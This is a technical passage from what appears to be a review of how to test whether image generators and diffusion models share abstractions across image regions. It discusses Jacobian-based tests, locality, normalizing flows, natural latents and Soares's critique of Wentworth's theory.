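The linear theory is much worse at predicting which noises will give the most similar pictures. Faces closer to the linear prediction were more consistent across training sets, but the correlation was only 0.244, which accounts for about six per cent of the variation. A more detailed prediction, based on the covariance and the number of training pictures, had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the observed disagreement. The networks also disagreed by much more than the theory predicts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to nonlinear effects and describe the linear predictor as a baseline.

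Larger training sets reduced the disagreement mainly along the patterns with the most variance. Along patterns with less variance, it stayed the same or grew. In natural images, the highest-variance patterns are usually broad, such as overall shading. They are good candidates for information that distant regions share, but the covariance also captures them most easily.

A benchmark in another paper shows how much agreement remains after one allows for the covariance. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, used several methods to predict the pictures a trained U-Net would make from given noise. They report r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction. For comparison, they also used the pictures from a second U-Net, trained on the same data from different random weights:

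| Training pictures | r² for the Wiener filter | r² for the second network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (varied small photographs) | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| CelebA-HQ (centred faces) | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.47 | 0.97 |

For faces, the Wiener filter leaves 18 per cent of the variation unexplained, compared with 2 per cent for the second network. For digits, the figures are 53 and 3 per cent. Pixel covariance is therefore nearly enough to explain the agreement on centred faces at this resolution, but not on digits. The additional agreement on digits may come from something as simple as sharp edges, since an MNIST pixel is usually either in the stroke or outside it, and a Gaussian distribution cannot represent values that fall into two separate groups.

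A more basic limit of the linear explanation is that the Wiener filter has the same Jacobian, C(C + σ²I)⁻¹, for every picture, whereas a trained network's Jacobian changes from one picture to the next. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019) treats each row of the Jacobian as a filter that computes one clean pixel as a weighted average of noisy ones. These filters adapted to the structure of the picture in every architecture tested. The waves that Kadkhodaie and colleagues found also follow the outlines of the particular face, which a fixed filter cannot do. The covariance alone would not explain agreement between two networks on these adaptive patterns, but the disk experiment shows that the networks' common design still could.

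### Whether local dependence comes from the network or the images

The dispute about architecture has focused on locality, the tendency of a denoiser to compute each pixel from a limited neighbourhood of the noisy picture. Locality directly affects the region test, because if the left eye lies outside the neighbourhood that a denoiser uses for the right eye, the covariance between them computed from its Jacobian will be zero, however alike people's eyes are.

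Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from the fact that a perfect denoiser for a finite training set can only copy. Its estimate is a weighted average of the training pictures xᵢ,

x̂₀ = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖xₜ − αₜxᵢ‖² / 2σₜ²).

As the noise falls, nearly all the weight goes to the closest training picture. Kamb and Ganguli prevent this by building in two properties of convolutional networks. With locality, the weights for each pixel depend only on the patch around it. With translation equivariance, shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so a patch can match training patches from anywhere in a picture.

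Different parts of the new picture can follow different training pictures when the denoiser is local. Suppose the training set has one all-black picture and one all-white one, and the local denoiser sets each pixel using only the 3 by 3 patch around it. The perfect denoiser can produce only those two pictures, but the local one can produce any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

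This model needs no training, yet given the same noise, it predicted the output of trained convolutional networks with a median r² of about 0.9 or higher on four datasets. For a U-Net with self-attention, which lets distant parts of the picture exchange information, the median r² on CIFAR-10 was 0.77.

The neighbourhoods shrink as the noise falls, and they were less than about five pixels wide for roughly the last third of the denoising process. Kamb and Ganguli use this to explain why networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes produce trousers with three legs. When the fine detail forms, each part of the picture has to become a leg or background without access to the other parts. A quantity such as the number of legs can be shared across the picture only if earlier, noisier steps have fixed it.

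However, the theory does not predict how large the neighbourhoods should be. Kamb and Ganguli measured the size in trained networks at each noise level and used it as an input to the model. The good fit therefore shows that the networks behave locally, but not whether this comes from their architecture or their training images.

Lukoianov and colleagues argue that the structure comes mainly from the images. Their reasoning starts from the Wiener filter, which has no built-in neighbourhood but becomes local as the noise falls. As in the two-iris example, a distant pixel adds almost nothing once the pixel being denoised is clearly visible, so any good denoiser will then rely mostly on that pixel.

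On CIFAR-10, a U-Net, a DiT and the Wiener filter had similar sensitivity fields (rows of the Jacobian) for the central pixel, and these shrank as the noise fell, although the DiT has no built-in preference for nearby patches. On centred faces, a U-Net's fields depended on the pixel's position and followed long-range correlations, such as those between the two eyes, rather than forming simple neighbourhoods.

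They then kept the architecture and changed the data by adding a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 picture, always in the same place and in a single random colour. A U-Net trained on these pictures developed W-shaped sensitivity fields once the noise was weak enough for the letter to be visible. Distant parts of the W had only their colour in common, so this is a clear case of a network learning a shared quantity from its data. One could also test the region comparison on this network, where it should find up to three additional shared directions, one each for red, green and blue.

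This experiment shows that the data can determine what a U-Net's pixels depend on, but the network must also be able to use information from distant pixels. A U-Net can use the whole picture. One of Kamb and Ganguli's other networks, a ResNet, could use at most a 17-by-17-pixel square of a 32-by-32-pixel picture at each step. When both were trained on the same portraits, the U-Net produced better-organised faces. The theory described the U-Net better when it included each pixel's position, but it fitted the ResNet without that information.

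Lukoianov and colleagues also replaced Kamb and Ganguli's measured neighbourhoods with ones calculated from the covariance. This raised r² from 0.30 to 0.59 on CIFAR-10, from 0.80 to 0.90 on faces and from 0.28 to 0.49 on digits. The starting values are lower than Kamb and Ganguli's, but the two papers tested different networks, and one reports averages and the other medians. Even the improved model explains only about half the variation in the digits, so it misses much of what the two U-Nets in the table have in common.

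With few training pictures, the architecture matters more. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports that when different denoisers were trained on the same 1,000 CelebA portraits, some copied their training pictures and others did not. The data were identical, so their statistics cannot explain the difference. Wang and colleagues likewise found that the number of pictures a network needs before it stops copying depends on its capacity. In the revised version of their paper, Lukoianov and colleagues say the architecture's main role is to capture the locality patterns in the data, which leaves room for some architectures to do this better than others.

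### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

Three comparisons would help to locate the source of a shared direction, such as one that changes the colour of both irises:

| Comparison | If the direction remains | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Different architectures, same portraits | It does not depend on one particular design | At least one design creates or prevents it |
| Same architecture, portraits with the relevant feature altered | The network supplies it, or the alteration missed its cause | It came from that feature of the portraits |
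| Same architecture, Gaussian pictures with the portraits' mean and covariance | Pixel covariance is enough to produce it | It requires more than covariance |

The first comparison, between a U-Net and a DiT, is the weakest. The two networks move information across an image differently, but they usually have the same training objective and a similar optimiser, so their agreement could still come from something other than the training images.

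For the second comparison, researchers could recolour one iris at random in every training portrait. If the original network learned the matching colours from the photographs, a network trained on the altered portraits should have no direction that changes both irises together. Researchers could also add many portraits of people winking, to test whether GAN editors have difficulty closing one eye because such portraits are rare.

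The third comparison isolates the covariance, but one can also remove the covariance and keep a different kind of dependence. Suppose the left and right irises always differ from their average brightness by the same amount, but in the same direction in half the training portraits and in opposite directions in the other half. The covariance between the irises is then zero, so the Wiener filter treats them as unrelated, but one can still tell from either iris how far the other is from average. A network that learned this would link the irises positively in some noisy portraits and negatively in others. These links would cancel in an average over many portraits, such as the average over 32 pictures that Lukoianov and colleagues used to compare architectures. One would therefore have to compare the networks' Jacobians at the same individual noisy portraits, after subtracting the Wiener filter's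 Jacobian from each.

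## When does a low-rank result fail to show a shared abstraction?

A low-rank result fails to show a shared abstraction when the latent vector is too short for the regions to differ, or when the result depends on the arbitrary units of the latent numbers. The Jacobian can also miss something that two regions share, because it describes only the effects of small changes to the latent vector. Toy generators with a known structure make these errors easy to see, and most have a simple control.

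### A short latent vector forces regions to overlap

Suppose a generator has 10 latent numbers and two regions of 100 pixels each, and we fill its Jacobian with independent random numbers of variance 1. The rows of each region's Jacobian will almost certainly span the whole latent space, so all 10 principal angles will be zero. The 200 pixels then depend on only 10 common directions even though we have not trained anything, so this low rank is not enough to show that the regions share a compact summary.

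Raising the threshold doesn't help, because every direction is strong. The singular values of such a matrix typically lie between about 7 and 13. If each pixel has noise of variance 1, the two regions share about 28 bits. The regions also pass the second part of Wentworth's test, because fixing the ten directions leaves nothing to vary. This dependence comes from the length of the latent vector, not from anything the network learned about the world.

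More generally, if each region responds strongly to k of the d latent directions, the regions must share at least 2k − d of them. With d = 10 and k = 8, they must share at least six. In a face generator with 512 latent numbers, two regions that each respond strongly to 20 directions need not share any. The smallest angle between two random 20-dimensional subspaces would be about 67°, so even two or three angles near zero would be hard to explain by chance.

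This calculation treats all latent directions as equally likely, but a real generator may respond more strongly to some directions everywhere in the picture. Even random weights can produce some overlap, because the early layers feed every region. It is therefore better to repeat the whole comparison on untrained networks with the same architecture. Wang and Ponce's shuffled networks are a useful alternative because they also keep the sizes of the trained weights.

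One could also train a generator on pictures that join the left half of one portrait to the right half of a second, randomly chosen portrait. The halves would then be independent in the training data, so any strong direction they shared would come from the network or from imperfect training.

### The units of the latent numbers are arbitrary

In the earlier worked example, region A has a Jacobian with rows (3, 1) and (3, −1) for z₁ and z₂. The singular values are 4.24 for z₁ and 1.41 for z₂. If we replace z₂ with y = z₂/10 and have the generator multiply y by ten before using it, the generator makes the same pictures with the same probabilities. But the rows become (3, 10) and (3, −10), and the singular value for y is 14.1, so the leading direction switches from z₁ to y.

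The correlation between regions can also change with the variances of the latents. The iris Jacobian gives a correlation of 0.98 when z₁ and z₂ have equal variance, but exactly zero when the standard deviation of z₁ is a tenth that of z₂.

Expressing the latent vector in coordinates where it has a standard normal distribution removes this ambiguity. The only linear changes of coordinates that preserve this distribution are rotations and reflections. These apply equally to the input directions of both regions, so the singular values and principal angles stay the same.

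A nonlinear generator's Jacobian can suggest a correlation between pixels that are independent. Suppose two pixels are independent standard normal variables. One generator copies z₁ and z₂ to the pixels. Another first rotates the latent vector by an angle, in radians, equal to the vector's length. The rotation preserves the normal distribution, so both generators make the same pictures equally often. But in the second generator, lengthening the latent vector also turns it, so a single step can change both pixels. At some latent vectors of length 1, the rows of its Jacobian are 45° apart, which suggests a correlation of 0.71.

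Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, describe a way to reduce this freedom. They use a normalizing flow, an invertible network with as many latent numbers as pixel values, so there is no short latent vector to force an overlap. Invertibility also lets them calculate the probability that the network gives to each training picture, and train it to make those probabilities as high as possible. They keep the latent distribution standard normal and add a penalty proportional to

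Σᵢ log‖Jᵢ‖ − log|det J|,

where Jᵢ is the column of the Jacobian for latent number i. The penalty is zero if the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise, so it discourages the kind of twisting in the last example.

After training, an entropy-ordered flow sorts its latent numbers by how much entropy each explains, which is the average of log‖Jᵢ‖ plus a constant. If the pictures have a Gaussian distribution, training for probability alone leaves the rotation of the latent vector undetermined, but adding the penalty makes the latent numbers the principal components, sorted by variance.

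To test the method, Galperin and Köthe blended a handwritten 0 and a handwritten 1 in random proportions. The first latent number had an absolute correlation of 0.92 with the proportion, although the network never received the proportion during training.

They also trained flows with 2,352 latent numbers on small CelebA portraits with added noise. Without the penalty, every latent number explained a similar amount of entropy, whereas with it, the entropy dropped sharply after the first few and soon reached the noise level. The strongest penalty reduced the measure of column overlap from 1.104 to 0.012, while the average negative log-probability, where lower is better, rose only from −1.729 to −1.691. Flows can therefore fit the portraits almost equally well but differ greatly in how many latent numbers appear to matter. Taking the SVD would correct for any part of this difference due to rotation,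 but not for nonlinear twisting.

The region comparison is still necessary with an entropy-ordered flow, because the flow's columns are perpendicular over the whole picture but not within each region. In the iris example, the columns (10, 10) and (1, −1) are already perpendicular, yet both latent numbers affect both irises.

The result also depends on which variables we use to describe the picture. In the Gaussian example, the average brightness of the two irises and the difference between them are independent, so someone who recorded these two numbers instead of the two pixels would find nothing shared. Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis made this objection about the positions of two particles. Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, which rules out variables that mix distant places. One of the critics was not convinced, since physicists often describe a group of particles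 by its centre of mass and the distances from it. When we compare image regions, we assume that Wentworth is right.

### Small steps can miss an abrupt change

Suppose two regions of an image each have brightness tanh(50z), where z is a standard normal variable, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each pixel. The brightness before noise switches almost abruptly from −1 to 1 at z = 0, so in about 98 per cent of images both regions are within 0.1 of the same extreme before the noise is added. They therefore share about one bit, the sign of z, which might represent whether a person is wearing glasses.

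At z = 1, the derivative is 50(1 − tanh² 50), or about 7 × 10⁻⁴². This is below any reasonable threshold, so judging by the Jacobian at this picture, the regions would appear to share nothing.

Computing the Jacobian at many latent vectors and averaging the squared derivative can show that the regions are linked, but it doesn't measure how much information they share. The derivative is greater than 1 in about four per cent of pictures, and those pictures account for nearly all of its average square, which is about 27. Replacing the 50 with 100 doubles this average, although the regions still share about one bit.

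With a GAN, one can draw many latent vectors and correlate the brightness of the two regions across the pictures, which here gives a correlation of almost 1. Resampling also detects the link. If one redraws the first region given the second, its brightness nearly always returns to the same extreme, so its variance is little more than that of the noise, compared with about 1 across different pictures.

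The opposite error occurs when the derivative is large but the change in brightness soon reverses. If both regions contain the term 0.01 sin(1000z), the derivative can reach 10, but the brightness never changes by more than 0.02. With the same pixel noise, the regions share only about 0.00002 bits.

Chen and colleagues compare the network's actual response to a step with the response the Jacobian predicts. This check would catch this second error, but it would catch the first only if the step crossed z = 0. A step of 0.1 from z = 1 changes almost nothing, as the Jacobian predicts, so the approximation looks excellent. The steps should therefore be about as large as the differences between typical latent vectors.

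### Large changes can carry little information

A latent number can change two regions a lot, and yet we can learn little from it about what they share. Suppose one pixel in region A has brightness 10s + 100a, one pixel in region B has brightness 10s + 100b, and a second pixel in each region has brightness 0.1t. Here s, t, a and b are independent standard normal variables, and every pixel also has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

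A step in s changes each region a hundred times as much as an equal step in t. But a and b contribute far more variation to the first pair of pixels than s does, so that pair shares only about 0.00007 bits, while the second pair shares 2.83 bits. An SVD of J_A J_Bᵀ would rank s far above t, with singular values of 100 and 0.01. Canonical correlations, which account for the variation within each region, correctly rank t above s.

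The total amount of information in a picture can be just as misleading, because most of it may be local. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (Premkumar, 2026) uses total correlation, which is the sum of the entropies of the individual pixels minus the entropy of the whole picture. It is zero only if all the pixels are independent, and for two pixels it equals their mutual information.

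Total correlation can be large without any long-range link. Suppose a row of 1,000 pixels has Gaussian brightnesses, and each pixel depends directly only on the one before it, with a correlation of 0.99. Each pixel after the first adds 2.83 bits of total correlation, for a total of about 2,800 bits. But the first and last pixels have a correlation of only 0.00004, so they share almost no information.

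Premkumar argues that real pictures are similar. To reproduce a texture, a diffusion model has to match neighbouring pixels precisely. Noise destroys these relations first, so the model has to restore them in the last steps of generation. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the amount of information supplied per unit of time rose sharply near the end. He concludes that fine detail takes up a large fraction of the information in a diffusion model that works directly on pixels.

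He also trained diffusion models alongside a second network that compressed each picture into two summaries, one for low noise and one for high noise. On MNIST, when the low-noise summary covered only the lowest tenth of the process, it showed almost no grouping by digit, while the high-noise summary formed clear groups. The low-noise summary contained more information about the digits as he extended its range.

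The information that pictures share with their class labels was only about 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the total. A label with ten possible values can carry at most 3.3 bits, which makes the small ratio less surprising. Pose, lighting and colour may also link distant regions without affecting the label, so the ratio is weak evidence of how much information those regions share. Premkumar also had no exact values for real pictures to check his estimates against.

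Texture can give each region a high effective rank without adding anything to what distant regions share. When testing a diffusion model, it helps to include noise levels that hide the texture but leave larger structures uncertain.

### The same pictures can come from different mechanisms

Suppose two generators produce the same picture from any given latent vector, but one calculates an iris colour once and copies it to both eyes, while the other has two separate groups of units that each calculate the colour from the same latent number. Their region Jacobians are also identical, so comparing their outputs cannot show which generator has a single internal variable for eye colour. A reader raised this objection to Wentworth's experiment with digit generators.

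Changing a unit inside each network while holding the latent vector fixed can distinguish the two mechanisms. Changing the colour unit in the first generator alters both eyes, while changing either unit in the second alters only one eye. Region Jacobians with respect to an inner layer would show the same difference. These checks are unnecessary if the claim is only about the pictures.

The theory of natural latents does not identify the mechanism either. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if two variables are both natural latents over the same parts, each determines the other. This applies to two networks that generate the same distribution of pictures, even if they work differently inside. The result concerns only what information the variables contain, not how easy that information is to extract.

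Other critics gave the example of a one-way permutation, which scrambles data in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If one network stored the eye colour plainly and another stored it scrambled, each version would determine the other, but nobody could feasibly recover the colour from the scrambled version. Wentworth accepted the criticism and said representation had become the main topic of his work.

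### Shared directions and human concepts

Some shared directions are real regularities in the data but don't match anything a person would name. Galperin and Köthe also trained flows on EMNIST, another collection of handwritten characters. The flows encoded features such as slant and thickness in the latent numbers that explained the most entropy. Some of the numbers that explained little entropy produced patterns that looked like artefacts of shrinking the images. The researchers didn't find these patterns in MNIST, and they suspect the patterns come from how EMNIST's makers processed the original scans. If such a pattern covered the whole picture, distant regions would share it, although it has nothing to do with handwriting.

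Statisticians encountered a similar problem with factor analysis, which uses a few hidden variables to explain the correlations among many measurements. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 criticism of investigators who name factors and then imply that the factors have "a reality of their own". He argued that if "verbal ability" is defined as whatever certain tests have in common, the term is only shorthand for the correlations between those tests. But he thought hidden variables could be useful when a scientist has a theory about what they represent.

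The same caution applies to a direction that someone names "gaze" after looking at a few edited portraits. One could ask people who don't know how the researchers found the direction to describe the change it makes. The test should include random directions for comparison, since Wang and Ponce's participants found those just as easy to describe. A good name should also let people predict what the direction will do to new portraits.

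### Soares's criticism of the theory

The errors described so far concern measurements. *A rough and incomplete review*, a 2023 critique by Nate Soares, questions the theory behind those measurements. Soares had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. He liked Wentworth's aims and intuitions but found the technical results "oversold and underwhelming".

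Soares's most specific complaint was about an early theorem on resampling. The theorem concerns a process that repeatedly redraws one of infinitely many variables given all the others. Wentworth claimed that once one knows everything this process leaves unchanged, the variables far along any sequence contain almost no further information about the system. Soares did not dispute this, but he could not find a version for finite systems. He also constructed an example in which the mutual information in the infinite system was not the limit of its values in larger and larger finite ones. He therefore could not see how the theorem would apply to an everyday concept such as a window, since there are only finitely many windows.

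Soares also thought that Wentworth had assumed part of what he needed to explain. In a survey of people's heights, the sample's mean and variance can summarise nearly everything it reveals about the population. Wentworth relied on a theorem about systems that have such short summaries, but Soares wanted to know why so many systems have them and how to find them. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap. Similarly, for images, a small number of shared directions does not guarantee that one can work out the shared quantities from a single region with a simple calculation.

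Wentworth replied that their discussions took place when he was most optimistic about how widely his results applied, and that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend them to finite systems. He doubted that this fully explained the disagreement. Another commenter had not felt misled, because Wentworth had always presented the mathematics to him as tentative. Soares had heard similar caveats and still thought Wentworth had oversold the results.

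The later work on natural latents answers the complaint about infinity, because Wentworth and Lorell's theorems apply to as few as two parts and include explicit error bounds. The theorems do not show that windows or faces have natural latents. According to their paper, two parts have an exact natural latent only if some function of the first always equals some function of the second, and the parts are independent given that shared value. Experiments are needed to test whether two image regions come close to meeting this condition.

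A natural latent can also be large. If the right half of every picture exactly mirrors the left, the left half is a perfect natural latent over the two halves, but it may consist of millions of numbers. Wentworth told other critics that, based on intuitions from physics, he had for a time treated exact constraints between distant parts as if they implied a short summary. He conceded that this is arguably false in general. Low rank and the natural latent conditions therefore need separate tests.

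Soares also expected that a definition loose enough to count windows as natural abstractions would count a great many other things too, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which ones it used. If he is right, two generators could each learn genuine shared quantities but emphasise different ones.

### What each test can support

| Test | What it can support | What it cannot support | Controls |
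|---|---|---|---|
| Region Jacobians at one picture | The same small latent steps change both regions | A link across all pictures, or one that training produced | Known latent distribution, many latent vectors, untrained networks |
| Canonical correlations from Jacobians | An estimate of the shared information near one picture | The information carried by large or abrupt changes | Stated noise level, correlations across many generated pictures |
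| Local editing | A region has some variation of its own | Which distant regions share a quantity | Edits of equal strength, separate measurements for each distant region |
| Redrawing one region given another | One region carries information about the other | A small variable that explains the whole link | Random draws instead of best guesses, hidden borders |
| Partly redrawing the whole picture | Distant patches change together | What the patches share, or a hierarchy of causes | Data without a hierarchy, features computed separately for each patch |
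| Comparing separately trained generators | The link does not depend on one training run | The same internal mechanism, or an origin in the images | Different architectures, altered training pictures, changes to inner units |
| Asking people to describe a direction | The direction produces a recognisable change | The network's use of the same concept | Random directions, participants who don't know the source, new pictures |
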